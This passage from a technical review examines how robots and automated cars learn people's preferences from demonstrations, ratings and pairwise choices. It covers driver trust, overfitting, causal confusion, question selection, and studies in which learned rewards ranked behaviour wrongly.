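speed wanted from the car − own speed = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust

The formula predicts that drivers with the lowest level of trust want a car that goes 7.8 km/h slower than they do. At the middle level they want it 3.8 km/h slower, and at the highest level 0.2 km/h faster. Trust accounts for only 15 per cent of the variation, so two people who trust cars equally may still want quite different speeds.

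Nobody in either questionnaire study felt a car brake or saw a lorry close ahead. Delmas and colleagues also asked for the two speeds together, which encourages people to think about how the speeds should differ. Some participants may have given similar numbers to seem consistent, and others may have lowered the second one because a cautious answer seemed sensible.

### How well people know their own driving

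Questionnaires depend on people knowing how they drive. Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2025) tested how well people do in *Self-perception versus objective driving behavior*. They had 62 Germans fill in a long questionnaire about their driving and then drive an instrumented car on real roads. The questionnaire scored each person on six driving styles, including risky, anxious and careful. The researchers compared these scores with 180 measurements of each person's driving on country roads.

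Drivers' descriptions of themselves partly matched their acceleration and jerk. People with high scores for risky driving varied their acceleration more (r = .47), and anxious drivers took bends with less sideways force. But the scores did little to predict where people placed the car in the lane or how they cut corners, both of which differed a lot between drivers. Some of the matches may also be due to chance, because the researchers calculated 1,080 correlations and found about 31 with p below .01, when chance alone would produce about 11.

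The questionnaire asked about habits and feelings at the wheel, not distances and times, so a loose match is unsurprising. A direct question about a broad quality can do better. Vasile and colleagues asked people to rate their own driving on a five-point scale from calm to sporty, and the answers ranked them in a similar order to the measured scores (τ = .49). People can apparently tell an engineer that they drive briskly, but the engineer would still have to watch them to find out how they take a bend.

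Vasile and colleagues also asked participants how a passenger would describe their driving. These answers were slightly sportier than the participants' descriptions of their own driving (2.90 compared with 2.62). People seem to know that the same drive feels faster to a passenger. That difference may be why a car that copied their driving exactly would feel faster to them than they think they drive.

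### Whether ratings hold over a year

Correcting a demonstration to fit a rating has little point if people change their minds from month to month. In *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people on automated drives in a simulator, and again a year later. During each drive, participants pressed a lever harder the more uncomfortable they felt. One drive went through a city, past roadworks, traffic lights and a stationary bus. In the other, the car came up behind a slower lorry three times.

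The people who reported the most discomfort the first time mostly did so again a year later. The correlation was .71 for the city drive and .82 for the lorry drive, even though the researchers had made the second lorry drive more alarming by having the car get within 2.7 metres instead of 9.2.

Those figures show that the lever recorded more than noise, but they describe how readily a person reports discomfort, not which driving style the person prefers. Discomfort in the first city drive correlated more closely with discomfort behind the lorry on the same day (.78) than with discomfort in the identical city drive a year later (.71). Much of the consistency between the two years therefore probably came from a general tendency to press the lever. Seven people did not press it at all in the first city drive, and four of them did not press it in the second either. Since each drive used only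 one driving style, the study can't show whether someone who preferred a two-second gap one year would still prefer it the next.

### Three explanations for the same mismatch

Suppose a woman usually leaves a gap of 1.2 seconds to the car in front. As a passenger in an automated car, she tries several gaps and rates 1.8 seconds the best. There are at least three explanations. She may follow too closely by mistake when she drives. She may want 1.2 seconds as a driver and 1.8 as a passenger. Or the rating may be a poor guide to what she wants, perhaps because she does not yet trust the car. A robot should draw a different conclusion in each case, but it cannot tell from these data which explanation is right.

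| Explanation | Gap when the car drives her | Gap to aim for when it assists her own driving |
|---|---|---|
| She makes errors when driving | 1.8 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| She wants different things in the two roles | 1.8 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| She distrusts the car | 1.8 seconds now, perhaps less later | 1.2 seconds |

Real people may well fit more than one row. The evidence nevertheless bears on each explanation differently.

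### Errors at the wheel

If self-inconsistency comes from poor control of the car, it should shrink as the controls get better, be small among experienced drivers in ordinary cars, and disappear when people only have to name a speed. The weak brake in the student experiment by Basu and colleagues fits this explanation, but the questionnaires don't, because writing down 128 km/h for oneself and 125 km/h for the car involves no driving.

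A more serious possibility is that drivers misjudge their own driving. A driver may not know clearly how closely they follow, and may dislike the gap as soon as they see it from the passenger seat. Drivers' descriptions of themselves matched their measured lane position only loosely, and many students failed to recognise their own driving, both of which are consistent with this. Asking drivers to demonstrate the style they want would not correct the error, because they would sincerely believe they were already driving that way. If so, one would expect the nearly identical scores that Vasile and colleagues recorded.

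In this case, a robot should rely on the rating over the demonstration and treat the difference as a systematic error. If a driver's ratings show that they habitually follow 0.6 seconds too closely, the robot can add 0.6 seconds to the gaps they demonstrate on other roads.

### Different wishes in different seats

It would make sense for people to want a larger safety margin as passengers than as drivers, because a driver who sees brake lights ahead can respond at once, while a passenger has to hope the driver has seen them too. If they do want one, neither the demonstration nor the rating is mistaken.

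If this explanation is right, people should be more cautious as passengers than as drivers even when another human is driving. In *The effect of perceived control on risk taking* (Horswill and McKenna, 1999), 96 drivers watched road films shot from a driver's viewpoint and chose the speed they would want. Half imagined that they were driving, and half that they were passengers. Those who imagined driving chose speeds averaging 10.0 km/h above that of the filmed car, compared with 6.3 km/h for those who imagined being passengers, according to *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads* (Starkey and Charlton, 2020). The difference of 3.7 km/h is close to the one that Delmas and colleagues found for automated cars, although this study involved no automation.

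Horswill and McKenna found no significant effect on following distance, overtaking or the gaps in traffic that people would pull into. So their result helps explain why people might want a slower car, but not why they might want one that follows at a greater distance.

They interpret the higher speeds as an illusion of control, meaning that people are too confident of a good outcome when they are in charge of it. Consistent with this, Hammond and Horswill's *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour* found that people with a strong desire for control intended to drive faster and would pull out into smaller gaps. If the confidence is an illusion, the driver's speed is another driving error. If being in control does make a given speed safer for that person, both speeds are right for their situation. The speeds people choose can't show which explanation is correct,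 because drivers would choose the same speed whether their confidence was justified or not.

Evidence from real roads is mixed. Starkey and Charlton took 13 drivers and 10 passengers along 180 km of rural roads in New Zealand and asked them how unsafe they felt at 13 places. The drivers felt safer than the passengers, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .075). A careful research assistant drove the passengers, so if anything they had less reason to worry than the drivers.

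Dow, Brennan and Parkinson (2018), in *Assessment of Speed Choice During High Speed Horizontal Curves*, found the reverse. They drove 25 people round a test track in a van. At first the participants only pressed a pedal if the speed made them uncomfortable. Later they chose the speed themselves, using accelerator and brake pedals that sent beeps to the driver's earphone, and the driver adjusted the speed to match. On the tighter of two bends, 18 of the 25 chose a lower speed than one they had earlier accepted without complaint. On the wider bend, seven did. The researchers suggest that people grow more cautious when they are responsible for the speed.

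This result may not carry over to ordinary driving. Participants with the pedals did not hold the steering wheel, so they were responsible for the speed but could not correct the van's course. Passengers also might not complain about a speed they wouldn't choose. For example, someone might put up with 45 mph for a few seconds but choose 40 if asked for the highest comfortable speed. The researchers also excluded three people who had kept the accelerator fully down for an entire run, which removed those who most wanted to go fast. Still, the experiment suggests that giving up control doesn't always make people want a slower ride.

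The role explanation can also account for why the instruction failed on the motorway. People who demonstrate how they want an automated car to drive are still driving. They can see the traffic and have a foot near the brake, so a speed they would dislike as passengers may feel right to them, and rewording the instruction would not help much.

If this explanation is right, a robot needs two sets of reward weights, one for the person as a driver and one for the person as a passenger. Demonstrations are direct evidence only of the first, but they can still give a sensible starting point for the second, because the speeds people wanted from a car were correlated with the speeds they drove. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) simulated an algorithm that started from human driving data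 and then asked for a passenger's preferences. It found a suitable style faster than one that started without that data. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) proposes learning from what people do while the assistance system is driving. It notes that earlier work on personal cruise control commonly tested how well the system copied its driver, but not whether the driver was satisfied.

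### Distrust and unreliable ratings

A rating can be unreliable because people answer at random or because something other than the driving style affects their answers. Random answers would not have produced correlations of .71 and .82 over a year, so distrust of automated cars is a better explanation. If distrust is the cause, people who trust automated cars should want a car that drives much as they do, and others should come to want this as they gain trust.

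The first prediction has some support. It fits the formula from Delmas and colleagues and the group differences in the survey by Craig and Nojoumian. Beggiato and colleagues found that initial trust was more strongly linked to discomfort than any other personal characteristic they measured, although the correlation ranged from −.24 to −.53 across the four drives and was significant in only two. The formula predicts the difference between a person's preferred speed and their own speed, so a tendency for cautious people to distrust cars and also like going slowly does not fully explain the link between trust and preferred speed. But the researchers did not vary trust, and people who trust cars may differ from the rest in other ways that matter.

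The second prediction is largely untested. Vasile and colleagues found that trust rose after a single ride, from 3.47 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. The increase was similar whether or not the car drove like the participant, but they did not check whether people then wanted a faster car. Beggiato and colleagues found that discomfort in the city had hardly changed after a year, but their participants had spent only a few minutes in the simulated car, which is very different from commuting in one for a year.

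A passenger who worries that the car hasn't noticed a red light is uncomfortable even if it has. In the city drives, approaches to red lights caused some of the highest discomfort, and Beggiato and colleagues suggest that the car could show that it has detected the light and is about to slow down. A robot that learned only from the lever might infer that the passenger wants it to brake earlier, when a message on the screen might have been enough to reassure them.

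If distrust explains the mismatch, a robot should drive gently at first, but treat its conclusion as tentative and ask again after some weeks. Asking again would also help distinguish distrust from the effect of being a passenger. People who want a longer gap only because the car is unfamiliar should accept a shorter one as they get used to it, but those who want more room whenever someone else is driving should still want it after a year of daily rides.

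## Tests of learned rewards in new settings and against pairwise choices

A person who controls the robot well and wants it to act just as they do can still teach it the wrong reward function. A few demonstrations in one setting fit many rewards, and a wrong one may cause no trouble until the setting changes, for example when someone moves the furniture. Overfitting to demonstrations means learning a reward that explains the demonstrations in their original setting but ranks behaviour wrongly in another.

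Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses some for passing an obstacle on the way. The loss is a weight multiplied by the path's closeness to the obstacle. Closeness is 1 in the room where the person demonstrates and 6 in the room where the robot later works. Staying put scores 0. The person's true weight is 1, but the algorithm has inferred 2.

| | Training room | Test room |
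|---|---|---|
| Score for going, true weight of 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Score for going, learned weight of 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

In the training room, going earns more reward than staying under both weights, so the robot behaves perfectly. In the test room, it should still go, but staying earns more under the learned reward.

More demonstrations in the training room would hardly help, because going is the better option there for any weight below 10, whereas in the test room it is better only for weights below 1.67. A noisily rational person with β = 1, choosing only between going and staying, goes in 99.99 per cent of training runs if the weight is 1 and in 99.97 per cent if it is 2. Starting from even odds, the algorithm would need about 3,300 training demonstrations of going to favour the true weight of 1 by 2 to 1. One demonstration of going in the test room would bring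 the odds to about 8 to 1.

The robot in the example finds the best plan under its reward and carries it out, so a better planner or more practice would not get it moving. Its failure differs from the drift that affects imitation learning, which can happen even in the training room. The algorithm also hasn't fitted noise, as in ordinary statistical overfitting, because a weight of 2 correctly predicts what the person will do in any further run in that room.

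### Arms that never reached for the goal

Palan and colleagues came across this failure while testing a way to combine demonstrations with pairwise choices. They asked 15 people, six of them with robotics experience, to teach a seven-joint Fetch arm to bring its hand close to a goal while keeping it low and away from a block. Each person used two systems, in varied order. With one, they gave five demonstrations by keyboard, and the algorithm inferred the reward by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). With the other, they gave one demonstration and then answered 15 questions about which of two movements they preferred. The researchers chose these numbers so that a simulated user would teach the reward about equally well with either system.

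They then trained the robot in simulation on each learned reward and had the real arm perform three runs in a layout different from the one used in training. Participants judged that the robot taught partly by choices did the task better (p = .02) and preferred that system for teaching a similar task (p = .02).

Many of the arms taught only by demonstration did not move toward the goal. In several cases, the algorithm had given too much weight to avoiding the block, which was closer to the arm in one of the two test layouts than it had been in training. The arm would therefore have lost more reward by passing the block than it would have gained by reaching the goal.

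The study shows that overfitting to demonstrations happens with real people and a real arm. It does not show that choices prevent overfitting, because the two systems differed in the number of demonstrations as well as the kind of feedback. Many participants also had trouble with the keyboard, so the five demonstrations may have been poor. Palan and colleagues suggest that choices may be more robust to badly designed features and a lack of varied training layouts, but they leave a rigorous test for later work. They expected that better features and more varied layouts would also have helped IRL.

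Choices did not make teaching feel easier either. Participants rated the two systems about the same for ease (p = .30), although one required much less work at the keyboard. The computer took about 45 seconds to prepare each question, or about 11 minutes for all 15. One participant also struggled to understand what the two movements were meant to compare.

### When three demonstrations help less than one

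In a simulated version of the arm task, Palan and colleagues started the choice-based method with zero, one or three demonstrations. With one demonstration, the method learned the reward as well from 10 choices as it did from 20 choices with no demonstrations. Starting with three demonstrations worked less well than starting with one, but better than starting with none. They explain that good demonstrations are hard to give on this task, so extra ones made the algorithm more confident in the wrong reward.

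The demonstrator was a planning program that knew the true reward, so a person's difficulty controlling the arm can't be the reason. The program may have failed to find good movements for the arm. The formula may also be a cause, since it leaves out Z(w), the term that compares a demonstration with everything else the demonstrator could have done. Without it, the algorithm favours any weights that give the demonstration a high score, even if the alternatives score just as high.

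Suppose the block stands far from every sensible path to the goal. All the demonstrations will then keep a large distance from it, and each one will raise the weight on distance, even though the person made no effort to avoid the block. Three demonstrations will have three times the effect of one. An algorithm that included Z(w) would account for the other paths being just as far away, and would learn little about the block. Palan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if their IRL system used the same formula, the effect could also explain some of the arms' failures to pass the block.

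### Learning from the wrong cue

The robot in the two rooms gave the right feature the wrong weight. A robot can also learn to respond to something that only accompanies the right action, an error called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a person. If its camera shows the dashboard, the network may learn to brake whenever the dashboard's brake light is on, because the light and the braking always occur together in the recordings. On the road, the light comes on only after the car has braked, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. A network trained without the dashboard in view has to learn from the pedestrian instead.

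More information can therefore make a robot that copies demonstrations perform worse. De Haan and colleagues showed this in two standard control tasks and three video games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the network's input. The networks still predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly in recordings not used in training. But when they performed the tasks themselves, they needed many more demonstrations to match networks without the extra input, or never matched them.

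De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that had the same result in a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. Collision counts varied widely between runs, so the difference in distance is the more reliable result. Testing on held-out recordings can't expose this fault because the misleading cue still accompanies the right action in them.

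These experiments used imitation learning, but the same kind of coincidence can mislead reward inference. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a person teaching a robot to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. A robot that imitates the person may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. If the features include the distances to both objects, an IRL algorithm could just as well infer that the person wants the robot's hand near the bowl as near the cup. Both rewards explain every demonstration, and the difference appears only when someone puts the bowl away.

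The remedies need information that the recorded actions don't contain. de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could work with any subset of its inputs. To find the right subset, they either asked an expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions, or let the robot act and scored the results. *GABRIL* (2025) uses a record of where the demonstrator looked, which could distinguish the cup from the bowl if people look mainly at the cup.

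### Choosing which question to ask

Pairwise choices are another way to get this information, provided the robot asks about the right things. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, developed the method from Palan and colleagues further. (They report the same 15-person comparison with IRL, so it counts only once as evidence.) Their robot picks the question with the largest expected information gain:

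information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. H(answer) is how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. H(answer | w) is how unsure the person would be if their weights were w. A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

In the two-room example, suppose the robot considers weights of 1 and 2 equally likely and can ask whether the person would prefer it to go or stay.

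| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Person's average uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go or stay in the test room | 0.99 bits | 0.33 bits | 0.66 bits |
| Go or stay in the training room | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Less than 0.0001 bits |
| Two identical runs | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

An earlier method, volume removal, selects questions whose answers the robot can't predict, without considering whether the person can answer them. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a choice between two identical runs is among the best possible questions by this method's measure. A less extreme example of a question that is hard to answer is whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

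In the test room, a demonstration would have been just as informative as a choice. But choices also let the robot ask about behaviour that nobody would demonstrate. Even in the training room, it could show a person a run that grazes the obstacle with a closeness of 6 and ask whether that is better than not going at all. Someone with a clear path to the goal would never demonstrate such a run, but their answer would reveal how much they mind the obstacle.

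Bıyık and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing questions with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on the Fetch arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the questions chosen for information gain easier on all three tasks, and on the simulated tasks they also preferred the resulting behaviour. The researchers had asked participants to rank the features by importance beforehand to keep their answers consistent. Someone who has not thought about the features in advance may find the questions harder.

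The robot subtracts a fixed penalty from the information gain of each question and stops asking when even the best question's gain is smaller than the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, the robot in the example would ask about the test room but not the training room. The designer has to set the penalty, and there is no obvious way to measure a person's patience in bits.

Bıyık and colleagues also proved that asking for demonstrations first and choices afterwards yields at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it, but a robot that already has one can ask more informative questions. In simulations, the benefit of this order was consistent but small.

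The proof assumes the noisily rational model, so it does not cover systematic errors in the demonstrations. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that too many imprecise demonstrations might be harmful, but they do not determine how many a robot should ask for.

### Questions that start from a wrong belief

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem. A robot that starts from demonstrations in which someone neglected a feature may have to use its first questions to correct the mistake.

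In the new version of the coffee example, an apple is also on the table and someone is standing nearby. The demonstrator keeps the cup away from the laptop but neglects the distance to the person. The robot sorts the features into three groups, using the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of what matters for the task. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about the distance to the person, and assumes that the apple hardly matters. It then uses information gain to choose its next question, and asks about the person. It also tells the user which feature it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on that.

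In simulations with a seven-joint arm and 10 initial demonstrations, the corrected starting point improved results by up to 30.8 per cent over the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the correction and the explanation each helped the robot recover the reward, and they worked better together.

However, the language model has to sort the features correctly. After giving an explanation, the robot assumes that the answer depends only on the neglected features, so it doesn't update its beliefs about the others. If the language model has wrongly dismissed a feature as irrelevant, no number of these answers will correct the mistake. The simulated users also considered only the features they were told to consider, while a real person may still reject a movement because it passes too close to the laptop.

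### How little one choice reveals

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that a choice between two options provides at most one bit of information. Suppose a reward has three features, and each weight can take one of 10 values. There are then 1,000 possible rewards, and even a perfect judge would need to answer at least 10 questions to identify the right one. If the judge answers a fifth of the questions wrongly, each answer provides at most 0.28 bits, and the minimum rises to about 36 questions. If each question takes 45 seconds to prepare, preparing 36 would take 27 minutes.

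The number of pairwise choices needed to infer a reward grows quickly with more features, or when the reward is not a simple weighted sum. A demonstration can narrow the possible rewards much faster because it picks out one trajectory from a huge number of alternatives. Researchers therefore combine demonstrations with pairwise choices, even though demonstrations contain errors.

People may also judge by something other than the reward the experimenter has in mind. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers watched pairs of short robot movements and chose the better one in each pair, with each movement's score under the task's official reward shown above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the movement with the lower score because the other looked clumsy or indirect. An experimenter who treats the official reward as correct would count these choices as mistakes. But if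 the volunteers wanted smoother movement, their choices showed that the official reward was incomplete.

### Rewards that pass the test and fail in use

A neural network can learn the wrong reward even from tens of thousands of error-free choices. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a neural network on 52,326 choices for each of three simulated tasks. A program made the choices using the true reward. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

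| Task | Held-out choices the learned reward predicted correctly | Success of robot trained on learned reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was slightly more common in high-reward moments of the training data, so the network had learned to give a small reward for speed. The robot collected that reward by spinning much faster than in any run in that data. On all three tasks, the robot trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the successful robot did, so poor training of the robot doesn't explain the failures.

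The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's mouth but sometimes continued past it to behind the head. Nearly all the training runs had approached from the front, so the network had learned to reward a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance. When the spoon is 20 cm in front of the mouth, both measures are 20, and at the mouth both are 0. At 10 cm behind the mouth, the distance is 10 but the signed difference is −10, so the learned reward is higher there than at the mouth. Both rewards rank positions in front of the mouth in the same order, so choices between those positions can't be used to distinguish them.

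The large number of choices is exactly the number of pairs that 324 runs can form, so the network probably trained on the same few hundred runs repeatedly. The 1,770 held-out choices came from 60 further runs of the same kind, which explains how a reward could pass the test and still fail.

Tien and colleagues found several things that make the problem worse:

- Irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, gave the network more to latch on to. Removing them greatly improved reaching but did not help with feeding, where the misleading measurement was one the task needed.
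- When the simulated judge was noisily rational instead of perfect, the learned reward still predicted held-out choices well, but the robot's performance dropped sharply.
- When the network could not observe the food, the feeding robot succeeded only 4 per cent of the time, because it brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled what was on it. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food.

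Pairwise choices therefore don't by themselves prevent overfitting to a narrow set of behaviour. Tien and colleagues did not train an IRL algorithm on the same tasks, so their results don't show whether demonstrations would have done better or worse. Their networks also received many raw measurements, whereas Palan and colleagues used three features chosen by hand. With only those three features, a robot can't learn to value spinning joints, though it can still give an obstacle the wrong weight.

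The more promising approach is to keep asking people questions as the robot's behaviour changes. Anyone who saw the spoon go behind the head could correct the reward with one answer. Tien and colleagues recommend repeated questioning but explored it only briefly. They also tried penalising the robot for straying from the behaviour in the training data, and it performed worse.

Two newer methods try to learn more from each question. *CRED* (2026) designs the setting as well as the two movements, so the robot can ask about layouts that differ from its current one. Participants rated its questions 6.0 out of 7 for ease of choosing, compared with 4.5 and 5.0 for two alternatives. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has people give a reason for each choice, and reports much less causal confusion than with choices alone. A reason such as "the spoon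 reached her mouth" would rule out many coincidental explanations that the choice alone would not.

### Whose choices teach a car to drive

Choices also suit driving because a passenger can judge a ride without demonstrating it. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, had 15 licensed drivers make 100 choices each between two paths for a simulated car, then tested how well the learned reward predicted 75 more. The basic reward's four features were staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. Adding a feature that a neural network had learned from the same person's choices improved accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent. The four standard features evidently missed things that some drivers cared about.

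Katz and colleagues also show that choosing questions purely for information gain can produce silly ones. One such question was a choice between a car that crashed repeatedly into another and a car that left the road and reversed. The answer might reveal whether someone minds collisions more than leaving the road, but little about how they like to be driven. The researchers therefore showed only paths that were the best available under some plausible reward. Even so, the drivers saw a two-dimensional simulation, and people may choose differently when they can feel the car brake.

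Recent work on driving style often replaces the passenger with a program. Theiner and colleagues told advanced drivers to drive either comfortably or quickly and recorded 22 laps of a 2.4 km track. They sorted the laps into five styles, used four to give the algorithm a starting point, and built a simulated passenger from the fifth. The program always chose the ride more like the recorded driving. The standard method needed about 60 rounds of two laps each to match the improved method's first-round result. With a real passenger, those rounds would have required about 288 km of test rides.

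That is a large saving, but the simulated passenger wants to be driven the way someone drives. The experiments with own-style replays give good reason to doubt that real passengers want this, so the saving may be smaller for them. Theiner and colleagues allow for some disagreement between the passenger's answers and the driving data by giving the answers more weight.

In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose to derive choices from a passenger's emotions, which a camera or other sensor would measure during the ride. They tested this on three invented passengers. One passenger's emotion score was the speed of the car, while another's rose with speed and fell with acceleration and motion sickness. They tested each passenger at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness, and learning improved the average score in seven of the nine cases.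 The test shows that the algorithm can often use an emotion formula written by its designers, but it does not show that real emotions follow such a formula.

Mo and colleagues also assume that a passenger prefers whichever ride has the higher average emotion score, and that preferences stay the same throughout learning. But a passenger who is terrified for two seconds of an otherwise pleasant minute might prefer a ride with a lower average. And if people come to trust the car with experience, their early choices will gradually stop reflecting their current preferences.

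*STAGE* (2026) learns a continuous style value from comparisons between pieces of driving data, with higher values for more aggressive driving. This lets a car adjust its style smoothly, but knowing which of two drives is more aggressive doesn't reveal which one a passenger would prefer. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gets closer to people's judgements of a ride by using cases where a person took over from the automated car because of its style. It labels these cases automatically, with terms such as "too aggressive" or "too conservative", because labelling by hand was inefficient. Takeovers show what people won't tolerate, but a passenger may be mildly uncomfortable without taking over.

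Other personalised models still learn mainly from the person's own driving. For *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove through 20 simulated situations with a gaming wheel and pedals, and filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. The model learned to link each questionnaire to a way of driving, and further training rewarded it for driving as that person had.

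The model imitated drivers well. Ten evaluators compared drivers' recordings with the model's driving and rated their similarity at 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10 on average for the four drivers reported, two of whom the model had not trained on. Wang and colleagues describe this as alignment with the drivers' preferences, but similarity ratings don't measure whether a driver would enjoy the ride. The model accepts spoken-style instructions such as "I'm in a rush", so a passenger could ask it to drive differently. But a language model and human experts set the reward weights for each instruction, so two passengers who ask for a gentler ride may get the same adjustment even if one dislikes hard braking and the other wants a longer gap to the car ahead.
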